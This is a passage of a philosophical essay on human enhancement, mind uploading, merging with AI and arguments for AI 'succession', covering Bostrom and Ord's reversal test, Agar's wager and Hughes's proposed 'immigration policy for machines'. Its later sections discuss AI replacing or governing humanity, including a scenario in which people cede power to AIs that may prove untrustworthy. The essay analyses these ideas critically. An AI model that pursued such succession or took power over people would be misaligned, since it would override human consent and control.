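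McKibben extends the point to feelings. In *Enough*, he imagines a sixteen-year-old who feels happy without knowing why. She may be falling in love, or an artificial chromosome may be raising her serotonin. If her parents also paid for extra intelligence, she "won't be sure if even the questions are hers".

Unmodified people could ask the same question. McKibben did not choose his lungs or his stubbornness, and if inheriting them doesn't make his race meaningless, it is not obvious why getting them from a laboratory would. An engineered runner could also train for months and aim for a time at the edge of her ability. Unlike McKibben, she could wonder about the role of traits that someone else bought for her, but that worry is close to Habermas's complaint and has the same limits.

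McKibben wants society to stop at a threshold, which his publisher's description of *Enough* places at inheritable genetic change, where people go "from born to made". He calls these the most "anti-choice technologies" anyone has thought of, a line Bailey quotes in his hostile review, *Enough already*. McKibben argues that parents would lose their freedom first, since they could hardly refuse an upgrade that all their neighbours had bought, and that later generations would inherit the result.

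This line would be fairly easy to enforce, but it does not match McKibben's reasons for drawing it. An adult runner who took a drug to improve her lungs would have the same doubts about her performance, but would pass nothing on to her children. A child whose parents had removed the gene for Huntington's disease would inherit a change that gave her no reason to doubt her achievements. The line makes more sense as a precaution against competition among parents than as the point where life loses its meaning.

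### The reversal test

Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Toby Ord suspected that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. About 60 per cent of the customers with reliable service chose to keep it, and under 6 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58 per cent kept their unreliable service and under 6 per cent chose the first group's.

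Their test for this bias works as follows when the quantity is intelligence:

1. Somebody says that safely raising everyone's intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would be good. Almost everyone says no.
3. That person now believes that the present level is better than any nearby level, higher or lower.
4. Intelligence can take a wide range of values, and few of them could be peaks of this kind. It would be a coincidence if we happened to be at one.
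5. So the objector needs to explain why we are. If no explanation is forthcoming, we should suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord consider four reasons to keep human intelligence at its current level. The first is that evolution might have found the best level, as it probably did for the size of the heart. But evolution selected for having descendants, not for living well, and large brains were a disadvantage when food was scarce and birth was dangerous. The second is that the change might be expensive, but schools would have to rewrite their curricula only once, while the benefits would last. The third is that the change might be risky, but so is staying as we are, since cleverer people might cure diseases and prevent disasters. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans, with no way to foresee music or poetry. The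 fourth is that we have no duty to create better-off people in place of others. But that would not explain why existing people, who avoid eating lead paint because it would lower their intelligence, should also avoid becoming a little cleverer.

Some proposals fail the test for good reason. If everyone grew four inches taller, we would have to replace clothes, doors and vehicles and would gain almost nothing. So the current average height can be worth keeping even if nobody would have chosen it.

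The double reversal test deals with the drawbacks of change. Suppose a chemical that nobody can remove enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. Nearly everyone would use it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, and people will become cleverer than they were before the accident. If we wouldn't poison the water again to keep intelligence where it is, we seem to think the higher level is better, even after counting the drawbacks and risks of reaching it. In that case it would have been good to use the therapy even without the accident.

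The example is persuasive but slightly loaded, because poisoning people is wrong for reasons unrelated to the best level of intelligence. Bostrom and Ord's alternative example, using surgery to hold intelligence down, has the same problem. They accept that causing an outcome and allowing it may differ morally, and claim only that the consequences are the same, which seems right.

The test is most damaging to Kass's view of ageing. *Beyond Therapy*, his Council's report, raised problems with much longer lives and said the Council would not favour shorter ones, without explaining why the present length should be best. Kass's three generations might explain this, but they fit a life of ninety years or, if people have children later, a hundred and fifty.

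Sandel may pass Bostrom and Ord's reversal test because he isn't defending the status quo. They note that he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children than they have now. The test also doesn't defeat Kass's objection to enhancing people by means they can't understand, or McKibben's to engineered achievement, because neither man claims that people are already exactly as intelligent as they should be.

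### Cohen on keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011), a socialist political philosopher at Oxford, defended a bias towards keeping existing things that have value, even when something more valuable could replace them. Parents would not exchange their son for a more talented boy, even if they judged both boys' talents accurately. Cohen thinks something similar can hold without any personal tie. A town might keep its medieval bridge even though an architect could build a finer one in its place, because the bridge matters as that particular bridge and not only for how beautiful it is.

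The bias has a limit, which Bader (2013) states as a formula in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's essays. If the existing thing has value *x*, its replacement has value *y*, and the existing thing gets extra weight Δ(*x*) for existing, we should replace it only if *y* − *x* > Δ(*x*). If the bridge is worth 10 and gets an extra 3, a new bridge must be worth more than 13 to justify replacing it.

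Cohen's argument gives bioconservatives an answer to the reversal test. They can oppose both raising and lowering a quantity without believing that its present level is best, because either change might destroy something that already has value. Cohen also suggests that we must accept some things as given, which is close to Sandel's view and does not require a giver.

However, his argument is weak against small increases in intelligence. A woman whose memory improves by a tenth is still there, with the same friends and past, so nothing has been replaced. The poisoned water example supports this. If our present level of intelligence were like the old bridge, we should feel at least some regret when the chemical cleared and our intelligence rose, but hardly anyone would.

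Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, also conclude that Cohen provides no sweeping objection to enhancement and may support some of it. For example, a drug that stopped an old man's memory from fading would preserve something valuable that already exists. Cohen's bias towards existing things also has little bearing on designing children, since a couple choosing among possible children have no existing child to replace.

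Bader finds a problem with the bias itself. Once the town has built the new bridge, that bridge also gets the bonus of 3 for existing. It now counts for 15 against the old bridge's 13, so people who were right to oppose the replacement should be glad that it happened. Bader thinks Cohen should say that existing things have a status we must respect, rather than extra value. A bioconservative who did so would escape the reversal test altogether, since Bostrom and Ord do not rule out such moral constraints.

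*Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) offers a simpler explanation: people become attached to the things in their lives, and it hurts to lose them. This avoids Bader's difficulty, because nobody is attached to the new bridge yet. But Bostrom and Ord can weigh the pain of losing an attachment against the benefits of change, and that pain would mean little to people born afterward.

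Cohen's bias matters most for changes large enough to end something, such as a person's character or a way of life. The reversal test is weakest for these changes, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote. A small increase is unlikely to overshoot the best level, but a very large one easily could. Somebody who welcomes a better memory can therefore consistently refuse to become posthuman.

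## Uploading, merging with AI and being succeeded by it

The five main authors wrote mostly about genes and drugs, and some of their arguments apply to uploading better than others. Fukuyama grounds the human essence in genes, so an upload would lack it, yet an upload that could think and suffer would surely have some claim to rights. Habermas's objection does not apply when an adult chooses the change for herself. Kass's argument about ageing gets stronger, because someone who ages slowly still grows up and declines, while an upload might do neither. Cohen's case for keeping what already has value also gets stronger, because uploading usually means destroying the brain, which may destroy the person too.

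### Agar's wager

The philosopher Nicholas Agar built an argument on that last possibility in his 2010 book *Humanity's End*. *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* (Agar, 2011) gives a shorter version, which treats uploading as a bet on whether computers can think.

The case against thinking computers comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined sitting in a room with an English rule book that tells him which Chinese characters to pass out in reply to the ones that come in. People outside would take him for a Chinese speaker, although he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that computers also manipulate symbols without understanding them. Kurzweil's view implies that a woman who uploads and lets her brain be destroyed wakes up with a much faster mind, but if Searle is right, she has died and a machine with no inner life has replaced her.

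Agar suspects that most philosophers of mind reject Searle's argument. But he thinks that even someone who is 80 per cent sure that computers can think should refuse to upload. He puts no values on the outcomes, so the numbers here are only illustrative:

| | The upload is conscious and is you | It is not |
|---|---|---|
| Keep your brain | 80 | 80 |
| Upload and destroy your brain | 100 | 0 |

Keeping your brain is worth a lot whether or not you would survive uploading, because biological enhancement could still give you a longer life and a better memory. Suppose keeping your brain is worth 80, surviving as an upload is worth 100, and not surviving is worth 0. If *p* is your chance of surviving, uploading is worth 100*p*, so it is the better choice only if *p* is more than 80 per cent. You survive only if the upload is conscious and is you. If you are 90 per cent sure that it would be conscious,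 and 80 per cent sure that a conscious upload would be you, your chance of surviving is 72 per cent, which is too low to justify uploading.

The answer depends heavily on how good an upload's life would be. If it were worth 1,000 rather than 100, an 8 per cent chance of survival would be enough. Agar therefore argues that an upload's life would be only a little better than a long and healthy life with a sharper mind. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, because the first million buys most of what they want. He thinks the long and healthy life would likewise satisfy most of people's current desires. Uploading might even make things worse, because a vastly more intelligent mind might stop caring about its children. Agar suspects that parents find this as chilling as being unable to protect their children.

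Someone about to die has much less to lose. If keeping her brain is worth only 5, she should upload as long as her chance of surviving the upload is above 5 per cent. Agar accepts this exception but expects it to be rare, since he thinks medicine will defeat most fatal diseases before anybody can upload. He is guessing which of two very difficult technologies will arrive first. If uploading does, the wager implies that hospice patients have a good reason to upload, while healthy people should wait.

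In the book, Agar wrote that a probability above zero that Searle is right "is all that the Wager requires" (quoted in a post on the IEET site). Neil Levy replied in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might kill you is useless because it forbids too much, including driving to the shops. Levy is right about Agar's sentence, but Agar's 2011 paper also concedes that a tiny probability would not be enough. Levy's objection does not defeat the version of the Wager with explicit payoffs.

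Asking the first uploads whether they were conscious would not settle the bet either. They would insist that they were, but Searle would expect them to do so even if they were not.

Agar's wager doesn't depend on reverence for human nature, so someone who refuses the bet can still accept every drug and gene therapy that Kass and Sandel oppose. Some transhumanists agree with the wager's conclusion. IEET's *Transhumanism and Mind Uploading Are Not the Same* says that, short of ordinary suicide, uploading the mind and then killing the body is "perhaps the most bizarrely counterproductive possible activity".

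### Who disapproves of uploading

Kass thought that revulsion could reveal a wrong that people cannot put into words. Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018), in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, looked at who condemns uploading. Across four studies, 952 people read about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his body. The machines replace his neurons one by one and copy each to a computer. His body goes limp, and he wakes up in the computer. The readers then rated what he had done on seven-point scales.

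The pilot study used 268 Americans recruited online. In the next study, 160 visitors to a library in Espoo, Finland, read one of four versions of the story, in which the scientist's mind went into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The destination made no significant difference. A further 221 visitors read versions that differed in whether his heart stopped along with his brain, and in whether they described how he felt afterwards. Neither change had a significant effect.

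Differences between readers mattered more. In the last study, of 303 people recruited through Finnish student associations, approval of uploading was 0.17 points lower for each extra point on a seven-point scale of sexual disgust, 0.14 points lower for each extra point for valuing purity, and 0.21 points higher for each extra point for interest in science fiction. Together these three traits explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in approval. The best model in any of the studies explained about a third.

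Disgust at germs had no such link with disapproval, so fear of contamination is an unlikely explanation. In a university press release, *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), Laakasuo suggested that uploads could reproduce by copying themselves, which would make sex obsolete, but this is speculation that the study did not test. Readers' average ratings of how disgusting or "dirty" the scientist's actions were fell below 3 out of 7, so the story did not disgust them much. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* also cautions against singling out disgust, because in some experiments fear, anger and grief made people condemn others more harshly too.

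Laakasuo and colleagues report that people who condemn suicide were more accepting of uploading, but this finding may be backwards. They say that higher scores on their scale mean greater acceptance of suicide. If so, people who condemn suicide were less accepting of uploading.

A later survey of 1,007 people, *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, found the least approval of uploading among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their lives mattered. Uploading may offer these people little they do not already expect.

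These results help explain people's reactions but cannot justify them. A trait associated with disapproval might make people more sensitive to a real wrong or make them see one that isn't there. Traits associated with approval don't settle the question either, since a taste for science fiction is no better evidence about consciousness than a dislike of hearing strangers have sex. The experiments also do not address Agar's worry, because all participants learned that the scientist woke up.

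### Joining the brain to a machine

Merging with AI sounds safer than uploading because it can begin with a single implant. Most brain implants so far are for patients. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, describe interfaces that let paralysed people steer a wheelchair or robotic arm by thought. These devices are therapy, but they also give patients an ability that no healthy person has.

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, wants to go much further. He argues that AI will make people obsolete unless they merge with it, though Erler and Müller note that he is vague about how. Chalmers (2014) argues in *Mind Uploading* that we will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely" to match the speed and capacity of machines. If so, a person who merges with AI to keep up would have to go on replacing her brain until none was left, and she would then face Agar's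 bet after all.

Advocates disagree about how far to go. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2017 that merging was humanity's best chance of surviving superintelligence, and he has signed up with a company that plans to preserve brains for uploading. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) contrasts this with his statement of 1 May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them". The investor Peter Thiel told the New York Times in 2025 that people should be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. But *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) reports that he does not want to upload, because he would rather have his body than a program that simulates him.

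In his October 2026 essay *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes defends gradual merger by pointing out how much technology people have already absorbed. He lists eyeglasses, vaccines, cochlear implants and antidepressants, none of which created a new species with separate interests. He imagines a dementia patient who has a brain implant and later takes a gene therapy against ageing. She remains somebody's daughter and still votes, pays taxes and grieves.

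The philosopher Susan Schneider worries that at some point she might not be the same woman. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, imagine a clinic that sells a package called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. Whether the customer survives depends on what a person is:

- If she is her brain and body, replacing them ends her life.
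- If she is her memories, beliefs and personality, she might survive on a chip, but not if the enhancements change her too much.
- If she is an immaterial soul, she needs some reason to think that it would come along.
- If there is no self, there was nobody to survive in the first place.

Many transhumanists favour a version of the second view, on which a person is a pattern that could run on different hardware. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from Schneider's book *Artificial You*, tests this view with a story from a Robert Sawyer novel. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumour, pays a company to scan his mind into an android. The scan works, but he is still in his own body and still dying. He and the android have the same pattern, yet they cannot both be Jake. Schneider concludes that a person must also follow a continuous path through space and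 time, which the android has not done.

That objection defeats scanning, but it is much weaker against gradual replacement. A woman who has some brain tissue replaced by a chip each year follows a continuous path and leaves no second copy behind. Her main danger is losing consciousness without noticing. Agar compares her to a patient with Alzheimer's disease whose electronic assistant supplies every name she forgets. If chips cannot think, the woman's mind would shrink while her behaviour stayed the same, so neither she nor her family would have any warning.

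Hughes's examples do not address this danger. Glasses change the light that reaches the eye, and a cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve, but neither replaces the parts of the brain that produce conscious thought. Schneider told TNW (2019) that a few chips would not have a "dire impact" and that any cut-off, whether 15 per cent of the brain or 75, seems arbitrary. But an arbitrary line can still separate very different things, such as a full head of hair and a bald head. It makes sense to accept implants for sight, hearing or movement and to refuse them for the parts of the brain on which consciousness depends, even if nobody can say exactly where those parts begin.

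Turner and Schneider provisionally recommend biological enhancements instead of implants that replace brain tissue. That is awkward for bioconservatives, who have spent most of their effort opposing biological enhancement.

Torres raises the more practical question of who would own the computers running uploaded minds. Torres expects billionaires to keep everyone else out, but that is far from certain, since they might prefer to sell access. Even then, someone whose mind ran on a company's servers would depend on that company more completely than any employee or tenant does now.

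### The case for AI succession

Successionists want AI to inherit the future, whether or not any human minds survive. In June 2025 Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research business, held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion called "Worthy Successor: AI and the Future After Humankind". The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom Torres quotes, says he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces a post from 5 October 2026 in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. Many readers thought Musk was endorsing the replacement of humanity, although he did not say what should happen to people afterwards.

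The best argument for succession starts from the personhood view, on which a machine that thinks and feels matters as much as a human does. Future machines might know more than we do and have richer experiences, so a universe full of them could contain far more of value. Stopping them just to keep our own place would then be selfish, like one nation holding back all the others. Successionists can also appeal to a temptation that Stewart (2024), who opposes succession, describes in *The human biological advantage over AI*. People have made a world of plenty for some and suffering for many, and it might be a relief to let something better take over.

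Stewart replies that only a creature with a biological nervous system can feel pain and love, and that no one who has not felt them can be trusted with ethics. But he offers little evidence that a nervous system could never be built or simulated. His reply also concedes too much, because it implies that we would have to give way to machines if they turned out to feel.

Agar's wager is a better answer. If AI systems are not conscious, a future that belonged to them alone would contain no experience, however much they built. A dying patient may reasonably take a bad bet when only her own life is at stake, but successionists would be risking the lives of everyone else.

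Even if the machines were certain to be conscious, that would not mean they should replace us. On the personhood view, it is wrong to kill one person to make room for a happier one. No one has a duty to create the happier person, either. Bostrom and Ord found the absence of such a duty to be a weak argument against enhancing people who already exist, but it is a good argument against creating their replacements.

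### Hughes borrows Agar's argument

Agar's wider case in *Humanity's End* depends on species-relativism, his view that some values properly hold for members of one species but need not hold for others. On this view, a posthuman might be right to prefer a posthuman life, while a human being who loves her children and friends has no reason to want to become something that would not love them. The view is close to the partiality towards humanity that Pugh and colleagues describe, and it explains why a life that is better by some neutral standard might not be better for us. But species membership itself seems to matter little to the argument, because an upload who still loved her children would have kept what Agar wants to protect, even though she had left the species.

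Hughes, who wrote *Citizen Cyborg*, was one of the four transhumanists Agar chose to argue against, along with Kurzweil, Bostrom and the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey. Hughes still thinks Agar was wrong about enhanced humans, but in the October 2026 essay he uses species-relativism against AI. He argues that nothing obliges us to create beings that would replace or govern us, and that even a kind ruler we could not understand would still be a ruler. He thinks enhanced humans would arrive one at a time, through medical systems that voters can regulate, whereas superintelligent machines are arriving all at once, built for profit and opaque even to their makers.

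He therefore proposes "a conservative immigration policy for machines". New members of the moral community would have to be prepared to live with us as rough equals, under moral codes that both sides can understand. Machines could become legal persons in time, but only as they earned our trust.

Hughes's criticism that Agar chose the wrong target is only partly fair, because Agar had already warned in 2011 about machine minds, including uploaded ones. Agar accepted that Hughes's democratic transhumanism might work while the gap between enhanced and unenhanced people stayed moderate and fairly constant. But he doubted that any social compact could last between people whose powers stayed the same and minds whose powers grew exponentially. That objection applies to Hughes's position, because a long series of small enhancements could produce a being who was not roughly equal to anyone else.

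The immigration policy is also hard to reconcile with the personhood view that Hughes has defended for decades. A country can refuse to admit someone who is safe elsewhere, but a conscious machine that already exists has nowhere else to go. If it can suffer, it has a claim not to be made to suffer, even before it has earned anyone's trust. Hughes's argument is a much stronger reason to delay building such machines than to withhold protection from them once they exist.

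People other than bioconservatives have also urged caution about superintelligence. In his 2005 defence of posthuman dignity, Bostrom wrote that an AI programmer should have to make "a strong case" that launching a supposedly friendly superintelligence would be safer than the alternative. Because the test is comparative, a programmer could try to pass it by arguing that a careless rival would otherwise launch one first.

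### Extinction and change

Torres calls both uploading and AI succession "digital eugenics". Historical eugenicists wanted some groups of people to dominate others, and Torres thinks today's enthusiasts want a new species to rule. The comparison fits anyone who would replace humanity without asking, but not a woman who uploads only herself, since eugenics was monstrous because of what governments did to people against their will.

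Consent is also the strongest part of Torres's case against succession. Torres writes that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people oppose a takeover by superintelligence, and that its advocates have not thought about how the transition would go. The figure is rhetorical, not a poll result, but a tiny group would still be deciding for everyone.

Torres tends to treat several different outcomes as extinction. The same essay classes the blogger Scott Alexander as a "pro-extinctionist", although Torres reads him as wanting AI to transform only people who wish it. If machines killed everyone, transhumanists included, that would be mass murder, which can be condemned without any theory of human nature.

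Humans could also survive but lose control to AI. Torres describes *AI 2040*, a scenario co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in which people willingly hand all power to trustworthy AIs. A ban on altering human nature would not prevent this, because people's genes and brains could stay as they are. Kass's fear that man will become "a contented cow" still applies, because people can become passive and dependent without biological change. Fukuyama's fear of a world divided into riders and the ridden also applies if the AIs turn out to be less trustworthy than people hoped.

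Each generation might choose a few more enhancements until, after many centuries, nobody alive belonged to our species. No one would have been killed or overruled, so people who object to that future need to explain what was lost without relying on an argument against extermination.
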